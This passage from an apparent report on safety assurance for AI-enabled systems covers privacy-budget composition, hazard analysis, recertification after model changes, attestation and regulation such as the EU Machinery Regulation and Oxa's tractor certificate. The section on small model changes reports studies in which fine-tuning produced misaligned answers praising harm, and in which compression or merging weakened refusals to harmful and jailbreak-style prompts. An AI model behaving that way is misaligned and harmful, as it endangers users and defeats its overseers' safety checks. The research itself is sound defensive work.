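With differential privacy, by contrast, developers can calculate how much the guarantee weakens when they combine programs. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. Suppose a survey program reports a person's true yes-or-no answer with a probability of 75% and the opposite answer with a probability of 25%. A reported "yes" is then three times as likely if the true answer is yes than if it is no. If a second program independently randomizes the same true answer in the same way, two reports of "yes" are nine times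 as likely.

When programs run on the same data, their privacy limits multiply, so ten programs that each have a limit of 1.1 have a combined limit of about 2.6. Researchers usually write the limit for one program as e^ε, so the values of ε add up. A developer can therefore set a total privacy budget and divide it among the programs.

This calculation assumes that each program uses its own random numbers. If one publishes a count plus some random noise and another publishes the count minus the same noise, the average of the two is the exact count. Programs that share a source of randomness lose most of their protection, as backup layers do when they share a cause of failure.

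A braking system involves both kinds of composition. We can add up its parts' failure rates using the union bound, much as we add up values of ε in a privacy budget. Two programs that send conflicting commands to the same brakes are more like the two advertisers, and testing each program separately can't show which command the brakes will follow.

### Leveson's objection and the reply

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson rejects the idea of a safe part. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes her view that safety is "a system property, not a component property" and that engineers must control it at the system level.

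Her argument rests on the difference between reliability and safety. A reliable component does what its specification requires, but the specification may be wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's engines could shut down too early without a malfunction in either the legs or the software. Conversely, an unreliable component can be harmless if the rest of the system allows for its failures. Software-related accidents usually come from flawed requirements, so proving that the code meets its requirements doesn't remove their main cause.

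The same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, so Leveson's method starts with the accidents the system must prevent and works down to what each component, operator and manager has to do.

Rushby agrees that most forms of safety emerge from interactions among many components, but disagrees on what engineers can do about it. He relies on partitioning to block unintended interactions and on contracts to check the intended ones.

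A supplier may not know what the rest of the system will be like, and so may not think of the right assumptions. Rushby shows how a software tool can help find them. The example is a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker shuts them down if their results differ. The tool searched for cases in which the pair passed on a wrong result. Each time it found one, Rushby added an assumption that excluded it and ran the tool again. With four assumptions, the tool could prove that the pair worked.

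One of those cases can occur even when both processors work correctly. Suppose the task is to square a number and the correct input is 3, but faulty wiring delivers 2 to one processor and −2 to the other. Both calculate 4, so the checker passes on 4 instead of 9. Comparing the inputs as well as the results removes the problem. A simplified model that added 1 instead of squaring would have hidden the problem, because different inputs would always give different results.

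In *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, Black and Koopman (2009) consider dividing a safety goal among components problematic, but identify special cases in which a partial division is useful.

The two approaches can support each other. The duties Leveson's method assigns to a component can go into its contract, and the contract's author needs her list of accidents to know what to include. Her objection is strongest against a supplier who calls a component safe without naming the system it will be part of. In the Uber car, a contract for emergency braking would have had to include the assumption that the operator would act within a second. Writing this down would have prompted someone to compare it with the 18 phone violations. But an engineer who drew the system boundary around the software alone would not have included that assumption.

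### How to search

Developers still have no agreed procedure for showing that a search for unsafe interactions has gone far enough. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Controlling interactions between components*, guidance from the University of York, requires developers to find and mitigate these interactions. In a 2024 version, the entry on how to demonstrate this was "To be determined".

Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a good starting point. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what can command each part and what information comes back. For every command, they ask how it could be unsafe, then look for causes anywhere in the structure. The table shows this step for the command to brake fully.

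| How the command can be unsafe | Result | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The car hits a pedestrian | Path prediction discards her earlier positions when her label changes |
| It comes when it shouldn't | A lorry hits the car from behind | The camera reports a shadow as an obstacle, and no part checks the traffic behind |
| It comes too early or too late | Braking starts with too little distance left | The software waits for an operator who is looking away |
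| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car speeds up again before the danger has passed | A second braking system sends a weaker command, and the brakes carry out whichever came last |

Each cause leads to a testable requirement, such as "a change of label must not erase an object's earlier positions". The method doesn't depend on a component breaking, so it can reveal dangers that a list of component failures would miss. But it relies on the analysts' imagination and on an accurate diagram. If an agent had an unlisted communication channel, the diagram would omit it and the analysts would not consider it.

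Engineers can then test the suspected causes with fault injection, which means deliberately introducing an error into one part and observing the others. They could take a recording of a person crossing a road, keep the positions correct, and change the person's label every half second. If path prediction works properly, it will still place the person in the car's lane. This test needs no car, and it would have exposed the weakness in Uber's software. Engineers can also delay messages, make two sensors disagree, or simulate an operator who never responds.

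Such tests should measure intermediate errors as well as collisions. The Tempe accident required unstable object labels, a person crossing mid-road, an inattentive operator and the absence of Volvo's braking system. A test with only the first two might have ended without a crash because the operator braked, but the system would still have predicted the person's path incorrectly.

Engineers can look for unsuspected interactions by systematically testing combinations of conditions. With 20 conditions that are each present or absent, there are 1,048,576 combinations. If an interaction depends on only two conditions, eight well-chosen tests are enough, because they can include all four settings of every pair. But eight tests can't include every setting of every group of three, and the Tempe accident needed at least four conditions together. Random tests can cover these larger groups. If each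 condition has a 50% chance of being present in each test, a particular setting of four conditions occurs in one test in sixteen on average, so 47 tests have a 95% chance of including it. Neither method helps if the interaction depends on a condition that isn't among the 20.

Before letting a new group of software agents work together or giving an agent another tool, the developer can do a quick check by running the closure algorithm on all the capabilities in the group. A clean result means only that the known rules lead to nothing forbidden, so the developer still needs to test the agents together to look for unknown rules.

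### Certifying a new configuration directly

Some systems recombine their own parts during use. In *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?*, Bray and Cheng (2026) studied small wheeled robots that can dock to form a larger one and later separate. They wanted to certify a new configuration before the robots formed it.

A successful test of a whole system can be poor evidence about its parts, because healthy parts can compensate for a weak one. In one calculation, a motor in a six-module robot received only half its normal voltage. The robot still achieved 99.6% of the commanded diagonal movement because the healthy wheels pulled the weak one along, while the affected module alone achieved only 87.1%.

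Bray and Cheng's method starts with a 12-second test drive of the current robot. A neural network estimates the condition of every module from the recordings. A physics simulator then assembles each possible new configuration from those modules and predicts how well it would move in ten directions. The method subtracts a safety margin from each prediction and certifies a configuration for a job only if the result still meets the job's requirement.

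The margin has to cover all the predictions from a test drive together, about 200 of them (ten directions for each of roughly 20 configurations). If each prediction had an independent 90% chance of being correct, at least one would almost certainly be wrong, and a planner that picked the best-looking configuration might pick one with a wrong prediction. Bray and Cheng therefore simulated 100 calibration cases, recorded the worst overestimate in each relative to the prediction's uncertainty, and based the margin on the tenth largest. In a new case of the same kind, the worst overestimate has at most a 10% chance of exceeding that value.

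In just 0.95% of 1,050 simulated tests, the method certified at least one configuration for a job it couldn't do. When a faulty module left alone after a split could do the job, the method certified it 72.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the best earlier method. In 12.5% of tests, slightly above the 10% target, at least one prediction was still too high after the margin was applied, but most of these errors didn't change a decision.

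A separate experiment tested mergers between teams that had never docked together. The method certified 90.8% of the decisions in which the merged robot was capable of the job. Building the merged robot from its parts caused very little error. It changed only 0.07% of the decisions when the simulator had the modules' true condition, and 0.13% in a second, independently written simulator that included flexible joints and shifting loads. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the method had to infer only the faults and was given other differences between the modules, such as small variations in their motors.

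Bray and Cheng also separate predictions that the test drive supports from those that extrapolate beyond it. Moving diagonally requires half the wheels to turn 1.4 times as fast as in the standard test drive, so the prediction depends on a model of the motors. When the researchers made that model badly wrong, a version without a safety margin approved at least one incapable configuration in 34.5% of tests. A version with a margin did so in 1.2% of tests, but it also rejected many capable configurations, possibly because the researchers constructed the margin incorrectly.

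All the results come from simulation, and the method missed some of its targets, including one for robots with nine or ten modules. The results also concern whether a robot can move as required, not whether its movement is safe for people nearby. The approach suits these robots because their modules affect each other mainly through forces that a simulator can calculate. Developers of language-model agents have no comparable simulator to predict what a new group of agents will do.

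## Renewing the certificate after a change

The evidence behind a certificate describes one version of a system in one set of conditions, and developers usually change both. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Software-Defined Defence*, where military hardware stays in service for decades but its AI models need updates within days or hours. If every update required recertifying the whole vehicle, the certificate would nearly always be out of date. They want European defence projects to demonstrate incremental certification, which rechecks only what a change affects, between 2027 and 2029.

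### From the change to a decision

Change impact analysis means working out which claims and evidence a change has invalidated. The developer records exactly what changed, traces the claims and assumptions that depend on it, and marks their evidence as stale. After new tests or proofs, the assessor renews the certificate, restricts it to narrower conditions, or reassesses the whole system.

Besides updates, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists recalibrated sensors, new tools, new users and newly discovered hazards as changes. A newly discovered hazard can invalidate a claim even if the system itself hasn't changed, because the old argument didn't account for that hazard.

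Tracing is much easier if the developer has recorded the dependencies in advance. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register in which every piece of evidence has an owner, a review date and a list of the exact versions it applies to. The record also names the parts the evidence depends on and how strongly. The effect of a change then follows from a table:

| How strongly the evidence depends on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
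|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only marginally | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing authorisation until a deadline, but it can't justify giving the system more authority. Invalid evidence no longer counts, and the claim it supported becomes unresolved.

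The results depend on an accurate list of dependencies. In Srivastava's invented example, an AI agent pays refunds, and a separate check on the server blocks large ones whatever the model does. The register lists the test results for this check as critically dependent on the model, so a major model update invalidates them. If the check really is independent of the model, the retest is unnecessary. A missing dependency is worse, because evidence then stays in use after a change that should have invalidated it. Srivastava requires a retest when a record lists no dependencies, but this rule doesn't cover a record that lists some and omits others.

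Many small patches can also add up to a large change without triggering a retest. Srivastava leaves each organisation to set a limit. The method as a whole is a proposal that nobody has yet tested on a real system.

### Retraining the camera

Suppose the car maker retrains the braking system's camera model on images of snow-covered roads. (The retraining is hypothetical, because Vin and colleagues didn't use a learned camera model.) The table compares how this retraining and a new controller would each affect the evidence.

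| Evidence | After retraining the camera | After replacing the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the filter outputs the median | Still holds | Still holds |
| Suppliers' guarantees for the radar and laser | Still hold | Still hold |
| Proof that perception is accurate in clear air behind a car of normal width | Still holds | Still holds |
| Simulated runs in all other conditions | Rerun | Rerun, unless the old results cover the new situations |
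| Proof that the controller brakes when it should | Still holds | Redo |
| Tests of the brakes | Still hold | Still hold if the new controller sends the same full-braking command |
| Proof that the contracts together keep the car 5 metres away | Still holds | Still holds if the new controller meets the old contract |
| Measurements of the total delay | Rerun | Rerun |

The proof about perception remains valid because it holds for any camera output, so the developer has to repeat only the simulations for the other 65% of scenes. ScenicProver can then combine the new result with the old proofs.

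Some of the affected evidence is easy to overlook. The new model may take longer to process an image, which adds to the car's reaction time and can slow other programs on the same chip. The developer may have shown that the radar detects nearly all the obstacles the old model misses, but the new model may miss different ones. A second network that rejects unfamiliar images, like the one in SMIRK, also needs retraining. Otherwise, it might reject the snow scenes that the new model can now handle.

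The test results determine what the renewed certificate can cover. If the new model passes its tests in rain but not in snow, the assessor can renew the certificate for rain and exclude snow. That restriction works only if the car can recognise snow and respond safely.

The developer could also reinstall the old model, but its certificate applies only if nothing else has changed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot's learned fix can stop working once someone replaces its gripper. Similarly, tests of the old camera model may not apply to a car that has since received a new windscreen.

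The whole car needs testing when the change affects something that no single contract covers. Examples include a new way of sharing the processor, a second system that can command the brakes, and a move to roads with different traffic. Whole-car tests are also necessary if the old argument relied on them, as it must when one network does everything. Even when every contract still holds, a few whole-car tests are worthwhile because they may reveal an interaction that the contracts omit.

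Testing a model after every retraining also gives an inadequate model more chances to pass by luck. A car with a true success rate just under 99% has almost a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If the developer retrains the model twelve times without improving it and tests each version, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. To keep that chance below 5%, each version would have to complete 546 runs without a failure. The assessor therefore needs to know how many versions failed before one passed.

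### Replacing the controller

A new controller requires a new proof. The change may also invalidate test results for an unchanged camera, because the controller influences what the camera sees. If the new controller brakes harder, for example, the car's nose dips further, and the camera views the road from an angle that was rare in the old tests.

To find out which old results are still usable, the developer can run the new controller in simulation and record which speeds, gaps and camera angles occur. If the old results list a failure rate for each condition, the camera needs new tests only in the conditions that the old tests didn't cover.

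### Small changes to a model can have wide effects

To use Srivastava's table, someone must judge whether a change is small. For ordinary software, the number and location of the changed lines give some indication. Experiments with language models suggest that, for learned models, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects.

**Fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, can make it less safe. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025, cited in *Safety Offset Learning*, 2026) reports the best-known case. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the new model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for harming people, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*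 (2026) cites five studies in which even fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's safety training.

Developers can also merge two models by combining their weights without further training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), researchers merged a model trained to refuse requests with one trained to classify them. The merged models still refused but largely lost the ability to classify. The refusal training had changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as the classification training had, so it dominated the merged models.

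Another experiment, in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merged each of two tuned models with the base model it was tuned from. Scores on a test of toxic language worsened to around the base models' level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. A developer who reran only the second test would have missed the decline.

Merging models also removes the basis for reasoning from parts to whole. An engineer can check a contract at the interface where two components in a car exchange data, but merged models have no interface between them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that neither source model did.

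Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of six models and various storage formats. In ten of them, answer quality stayed about the same or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a small Llama model whose quality score rose by 8 points, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved it.

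Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three small chat models before and after compression to 4 bits. In one test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. One model produced harmful content in 18.0% of cases before compression and 24.2% after. In another test, with 400 prompts designed to get around safety training, a second model became more cautious, complying with 45.0% of the prompts before compression and 34.8% after. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

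Kaya then changed the two affected models' weights at random, by the same amount as the compression had. Some of these versions also behaved differently, but the average effect was almost zero. When Kaya scaled the actual rounding errors up or down, the change in behaviour grew or shrank nearly in proportion. The direction of the effect therefore depended on the particular errors, not just their size. Another format that stores most weights in 4 bits, Q4_K_M, did not significantly change either model's behaviour.

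The effect of compression can also appear suddenly. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the refusals of a model that handles images and text changed sharply as the share of weights removed rose from 30% to 50%. Tests with 30% removed would have given little warning of this change.

None of these experiments involved a braking camera, and most of the models whose size is known were small. But car makers also compress networks to fit them on a car's computer. Until tests show otherwise, it is safer to treat any change to a learned component's weights as a major change in Srivastava's table.

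A quick screening test can still help decide where to test first. Kadadekar developed one that measures how the opening words of a model's refusals change. It flagged all ten dangerous combinations and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low risk. But Kadadekar tuned the test on the same data, so it would need recalibrating for other models.

### Keeping the records current

An assurance case soon becomes inaccurate if it isn't updated as the system changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking each claim to its evidence and to the monitors that check its assumptions. If a monitor detects a violation, the software reopens the claim. After a change, an impact analysis classifies each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. Each claim also has an estimate of how much new evidence would cost,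 which helps the developer decide what to redo first.

When the results of one verification tool change, software built by Abeywickrama and colleagues rewrites part of the assurance case for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. Engineers still have to link the results of a second tool by hand, and the parts that would handle monitoring and later changes have been proposed but not built.

Other tools also search for affected claims, but they can flag too many. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a tool that follows recorded links between a system and its assurance case and relies on people to discard the false alarms.

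Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a template for the argument itself, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. The top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. Four kinds of support go under it:

- The developer followed a formal procedure for making the change and can undo it.
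- The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety tests.
- Measurements during use stay within limits that the developer set in advance.
- Records show who checked and approved the new safety case.

The test for a decline is too weak. If the old version fails one of 100 tests and the new version fails five of 100, the difference isn't statistically significant, although the failure rate may have risen fivefold. With fewer tests, even larger declines would pass. A better rule is to decide in advance how much worse the new version may be, then require enough tests to rule out a larger decline. Lee and colleagues use this approach in another of their templates, for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces.

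Which version the developer uses for comparison also matters. If each update may be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can make the system five points worse without breaking the rule. Comparing each new version with the one the assessor originally certified prevents this gradual decline.

### Proving which version is running

These records are useless if the car runs a different model from the one they describe. Attestation uses cryptography to check that the two models match. It relies on hashes, short digital fingerprints that change completely if even one bit of a file changes.

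*Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, 2026) describes how to do this part by part with a Merkle tree. For a system with eight components, the software calculates a hash for each and combines them in pairs to get four hashes, then two, and finally one for the whole system. Secure hardware can sign the final hash so that a remote assessor can trust it. If the developer replaces the camera model, the software has to recalculate only that model's hash and the three above it, instead of all fifteen.

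This saving depends on each component keeping its place in the tree. One of Sun and Evans's variants sorts the components by their hashes so that the order they are listed in doesn't matter. A new version of the camera model would have a different hash, so it might move to another position, which could change most of the tree.

Attestation confirms that the car has the certified model, but not that the car is safe. The hash would still match if the certified model failed to recognise motorcycles, or if the car had a dirty lens or worn tyres.

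A company that builds products on a supplier's model often can't check the model's hash. Lee and colleagues note that suppliers may update such models without notice. The company can ask for a fixed version in the contract. It can also send the model the same test questions every day and investigate if the answers change more than usual, but this won't detect every update.

### What developers may change without new approval

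Regulators have to decide in advance which changes a developer may make without new approval. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this with predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a plan with its application for the device, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

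If car regulators had a similar rule, a plan for the braking camera might allow retraining on more snow images. The plan would specify the type of network, the tests and the maximum failure rates. The regulator would approve it before the new model existed, so safety would depend heavily on the choice of tests. The experiments with fine-tuning and compression show that the tests must also cover behaviour that the developer didn't intend to change.

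The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If the system continues to learn after its release, changes within limits that the provider documented beforehand don't count as substantial. If a different company makes a substantial modification, it takes over the provider's legal duties.

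For many high-risk uses under the Act, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider carries out any new assessment itself, without an outside body. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval rules.

Dynamic certification covers changes to a system and changes in where and how people use it. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a narrow set of permitted uses and widening it as evidence grows. A drone might first be allowed to fly only over the countryside in daylight. If it performed well, the regulator could allow flights at night or over towns, and could withdraw that permission if new risks emerged.

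| Rule | What the developer may do without new approval | What needs a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Make the changes in the authorised plan, after passing its tests | Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and any new intended use |
| EU AI Act | Make changes that the original assessment covered, or that affect neither compliance nor purpose | A substantial modification of a high-risk system |
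| Dynamic certification (a proposal) | Use the system within its current limits | Any widening of those limits |

Dynamic certification gives the developer the least freedom of the three, but it lets a product enter use before anyone has evidence for every condition. Its weak point is the step from one condition to the next. Ten thousand safe flights in daylight provide little evidence of how a camera will perform at night. Bakirtzis and colleagues address this by testing in controlled parts of the real world, including situations where the developers expect the system to fail.

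### When field observations should suspend a claim

New evidence appears after release, and some of it should lead to the immediate suspension of a claim. One counterexample disproves a guarantee that is supposed to hold in every case. If a car's records show that its radar was wrong by 3 metres behind a car of normal width, the supplier's guarantee is false. The proof about perception in clear air relies on that guarantee, so it cannot support the certificate until someone explains the error.

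A claim about a failure rate allows for some failures, so the developer has to count them. Suppose the certificate states that the system misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000. If that is true, we would expect at most two misses on average in 2,000 emergencies. The probability of six or more would be less than 2%, so that many misses would be strong grounds for suspending the claim.

Problems should be caught before they cause collisions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording near misses, unexpected stops, human corrections and every time a safety limit intervenes. For the braking system, an increase in late braking would be a warning even if every car stopped in time. Each record should include the software version and hardware configuration so that engineers can tell which certificate the event concerns.

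Srivastava suggests deciding before release how to respond to problems. A serious harmful event would stop the system until a review is complete. Repeated near misses would require repairs. If a safeguard fails a retest, the matter would go to someone with more authority, and the system would stop if that safeguard was the only protection.

A period without incidents is much weaker evidence than a period with them. Suppose 1,000 cars receive the new camera model and drive for a month without a collision. If each car averages one real emergency a year, the fleet has met about 83 emergencies. Even if the system handled all of them, this shows with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than 3.5% of emergencies. If drivers braked first in nine cases out of ten, the system had to act only about eight times, and its failure rate could be as high as 31% at the same confidence level.

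Frequent updates make this worse because a developer who installs a new model every month never gets data from more than about 83 emergencies with any one version. Results from earlier versions count only if there is evidence that they also apply to the new one. Missing reports add to the uncertainty. Under Srivastava's rule, a lack of reports from something nobody monitors leaves the claim unresolved and never counts as evidence of safety.

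The developer can learn faster by letting the new model run in the background while the certified one controls the car. Both process the same images, and the car records every case where their distance estimates differ by more than, say, 2 metres. This produces comparisons on every trip, not only in emergencies, and puts nobody at additional risk as long as the new model doesn't slow down the certified one. Someone still has to determine which model was right, and the method can't reveal obstacles that both miss. It also can't show how the car would behave with the new model in control, because the certified model still decides when the car brakes and therefore which images both models receive next.

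## Judging the finished case

An assessor usually sees the case when most design decisions are final and there is no time to repeat the tests. The assessor therefore mainly reads, recalculates and chooses a few things to check closely.

### Six questions for the assessor

The assessor should first ask whether the top claim is bounded. "The car brakes safely" is unbounded because no single observation clearly contradicts it. A bounded claim names a version of the car, an operating domain, a success rate and a confidence level, so the developer can describe a result that would prove it false. The claim must also suit the party making it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives each party its own claim. A supplier claims that a component has certain safety properties, a manufacturer claims that the machine is acceptably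 safe for its intended use, and an operating company claims that it is acceptably safe in a specific use. A car maker that presents the camera's accuracy as sufficient evidence of the car's safety is confusing the supplier's claim with its own.

Every assumption in the finished case should have an owner, a person or company that has agreed to keep it true, and a check that reveals when it is false. Adler and Klaes describe an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. No other component can guarantee that a worker's clothes let enough heat through, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. The site operator then owns the assumption, and it is a bad sign if nobody has told the operator.

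A check can also be weaker than the assumption it is meant to verify. Suppose the braking certificate assumes three millimetres of tread, and the case relies on roadworthiness inspections to confirm it. The legal minimum in the EU is 1.6 millimetres, so a car can pass every inspection and still have less tread than the certificate assumes.

The assessor then checks whether each part's guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the parts that depend on it. In a bad case, someone has only checked that the guarantee and the assumption use the same term. For example, a camera guaranteed to give an "accurate distance" in 99.9% of readings is not enough for a controller that needs an "accurate distance" and relies on never getting two wrong readings in a row. Adler and Klaes recommend that suppliers deliver a formal assurance case with each component, linked to the hazard analysis, the architecture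 and the fault models, so that the manufacturer can see where each assumption came from. An assessor who is short of time can pick one interface and ask the developer to derive the assumption from the guarantee on the spot.

The assessor can check whether the developer has shown independence or merely asserted it by redoing the calculation without assuming it. If the top claim still holds using only the better layer's miss rate, the assessor can move on. Otherwise, much of the evidence should be about independence. A count of joint failures on a large set of shared cases is good evidence, unlike the fact that different teams built the layers.

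Judging whether the developer has searched properly for harmful interactions is harder, because a short list can come from a safe system or a careless search. A list of only component failures is a bad sign, and so is "none found" without an account of who looked and how. The developer can have two teams search separately and then estimate what both missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 interactions, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second team found two thirds of the first team's interactions, so its 10 are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together the teams have found 14, so about one is missing. If only 3 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40, with 21 still missing. The true number is often higher, because an interaction that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

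Finally, the assessor checks whether the evidence matches the deployed version. It doesn't if the test report covers "version 4" but the cars run a compressed copy of it or have the camera in a different position. The assessor can compare the hash in the report with the hash of the model in a car picked at random. For products built on another company's model, Lee and colleagues propose software that would let a government body or accredited third party check that the evidence is authentic and that controls remain effective. A registry would store each validated case so that auditors could trace changes.

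A bad answer to one question can defeat the case, however good the other answers are. But the assessor doesn't always have to reject the case, because the developer can often narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

### What TÜV SÜD certified for Oxa

In December 2026, the British company Oxa announced that the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD had certified a driverless terminal tractor, a vehicle that moves trailers around ports and freight yards. According to Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026), the tractor uses AI for safety functions, including perceiving its surroundings and avoiding collisions. TÜV SÜD assessed the safety architecture, including this use of AI. It also assessed the protection against corruption, meaning both tampering and accidental damage to software and data.

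In *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026), Oxa's founder, Paul Newman, calls the certificate "a world-first for Physical AI". TÜV SÜD makes the narrower claim that it had not previously certified machinery in which AI performs safety functions.

The division of responsibility resembles what Adler and Klaes describe. As manufacturer, Oxa is responsible for the complete vehicle, not just its software, and operators must assess the risks at their own sites. The certificate covers one specified configuration. Oxa also offers its system for retrofitting to existing vehicles, but these may have different brakes, weights and sensor positions, so the certificate is weak evidence about them.

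TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation requires stricter assessment procedures for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It also requires them for machines with such systems built in, but "in respect only of those systems". Newman told Browning that manufacturers can no longer certify machinery themselves if it relies on machine learning for safety functions. A notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by an EU country, has to assess it. TÜV SÜD (2024) announced that it was the first notified body for the regulation.

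The law therefore allows the compulsory outside assessment to cover only the learned system, but the safety requirements apply more widely. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover machines that work together as one system, as well as foreseeable hazards from any planned learning during use. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and it must record changes to that software. A manufacturer that complies can at least partly answer the assessor's questions about interactions and versions.

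Other requirements leave more to judgement. A fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, but the regulation sets no maximum failure rate for a learned detector. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. The EU has also not yet added detailed requirements for high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the European Commission to base them on the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. TÜV SÜD certified Oxa's tractor well before that date, so the certifier's own judgement of what counts as sufficient evidence probably mattered a great deal.

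When Adler and Klaes wrote, older safety standards were little help with learned functions. They assign each safety function an integrity level and prescribe development measures for that level. At the strictest level, a function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rates of learned models on common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Models have improved since 2022, and an error in one image need not cause a failure in an emergency, but this gap is why Adler and Klaes recommend arguing each case individually instead of adding AI to the standards' tables.

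A TÜV SÜD assessment of a driverless tractor can also mean quite different things. TÜV SÜD (2025) described its work for the German company Fernride. *Outrider safety system for self-driving terminal tractors passes TÜV SÜD assessment* (Osborne, 2025) is about an American system, and EVMagz reported on one from Embotech. The table compares these three assessments with Oxa's.

| Company | Date | What TÜV SÜD assessed | Basis |
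|---|---|---|---|
| Fernride | July 2025 | The safety and cybersecurity concept, as a step towards approval | The old Machinery Directive |
| Outrider | August 2025 | The safety system, with 14 mechanisms for responding to hazards | TÜV SÜD's own framework for automated vehicles |
| Embotech | 2026 | Functional and electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility and cybersecurity, for use on gated sites | An EC type examination |
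| Oxa | December 2026 | The safety architecture, including AI for perception and collision avoidance, and cybersecurity | The new Machinery Regulation |

A port that wants to buy one of these tractors should therefore ask for the exact claim and its conditions. The reports about Oxa's certificate give no failure rates or weather limits, so they don't show how well the tractor must detect a person in heavy rain.

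### Aviation and automated driving

In aviation, evidence about a learned component counts towards an aircraft's approval but isn't sufficient for it. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. EASA's guidance treats the learned component as an "AI constituent" with its own requirements. The applicant provides evidence about the data, the training and the trained model, then verifies the model again in the form that will run on the aircraft. The results feed into the usual safety assessment of the system and the aircraft.

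The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have drafted a process standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, to go with such rules. It treats the machine-learning constituent as a level between whole aircraft systems and individual items of software and hardware, which existing standards already cover. The draft concentrates on models that developers train in advance and then freeze, so it would not suit a camera model that keeps learning in flight. Compliance would show that a developer worked in a disciplined way, but a claim about the failure rate would still need separate evidence.

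The European Union's 2026 regulation requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, which will bring EU aviation rules closer to those for other products.

For cars, the UN's Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. The approval authority or its technical service audits the manufacturer's safety concept and tests the complete car. In early 2026, a UN working party agreed the text of a broader regulation on automated driving, which combines a safety case with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests of the vehicle, and monitoring after release. Under this approach, manufacturers can include evidence about components in the safety case, but the authority approves a type of vehicle or its driving system, not a component such as a camera model.

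In the United States, no federal agency approves an automated driving system before release, although some states require permits. The driverless taxi company Waymo therefore decides largely for itself whether its system is ready. Its published method sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the hardware and software, for example when the car fails to handle a sensor fault. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, and in-service operational hazards come from running the taxi service, for example when a stranded car blocks an ambulance.

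Before a software release, Waymo compares its evidence with acceptance criteria, including predicted collision risk and performance in collision-avoidance tests. Component evidence is most useful for the architectural layer. The behavioural criteria apply to the complete driving system in traffic, so checking them can reveal a harmful interaction between any of its parts, as long as the tests include a situation that triggers it. As with any whole-system evidence, though, Waymo has to check them again for each release.

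### What OpenAI's claims are about

No comparable certificate exists for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI has instead started to build its own system of safety cases and reviews. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents of model misbehavior.

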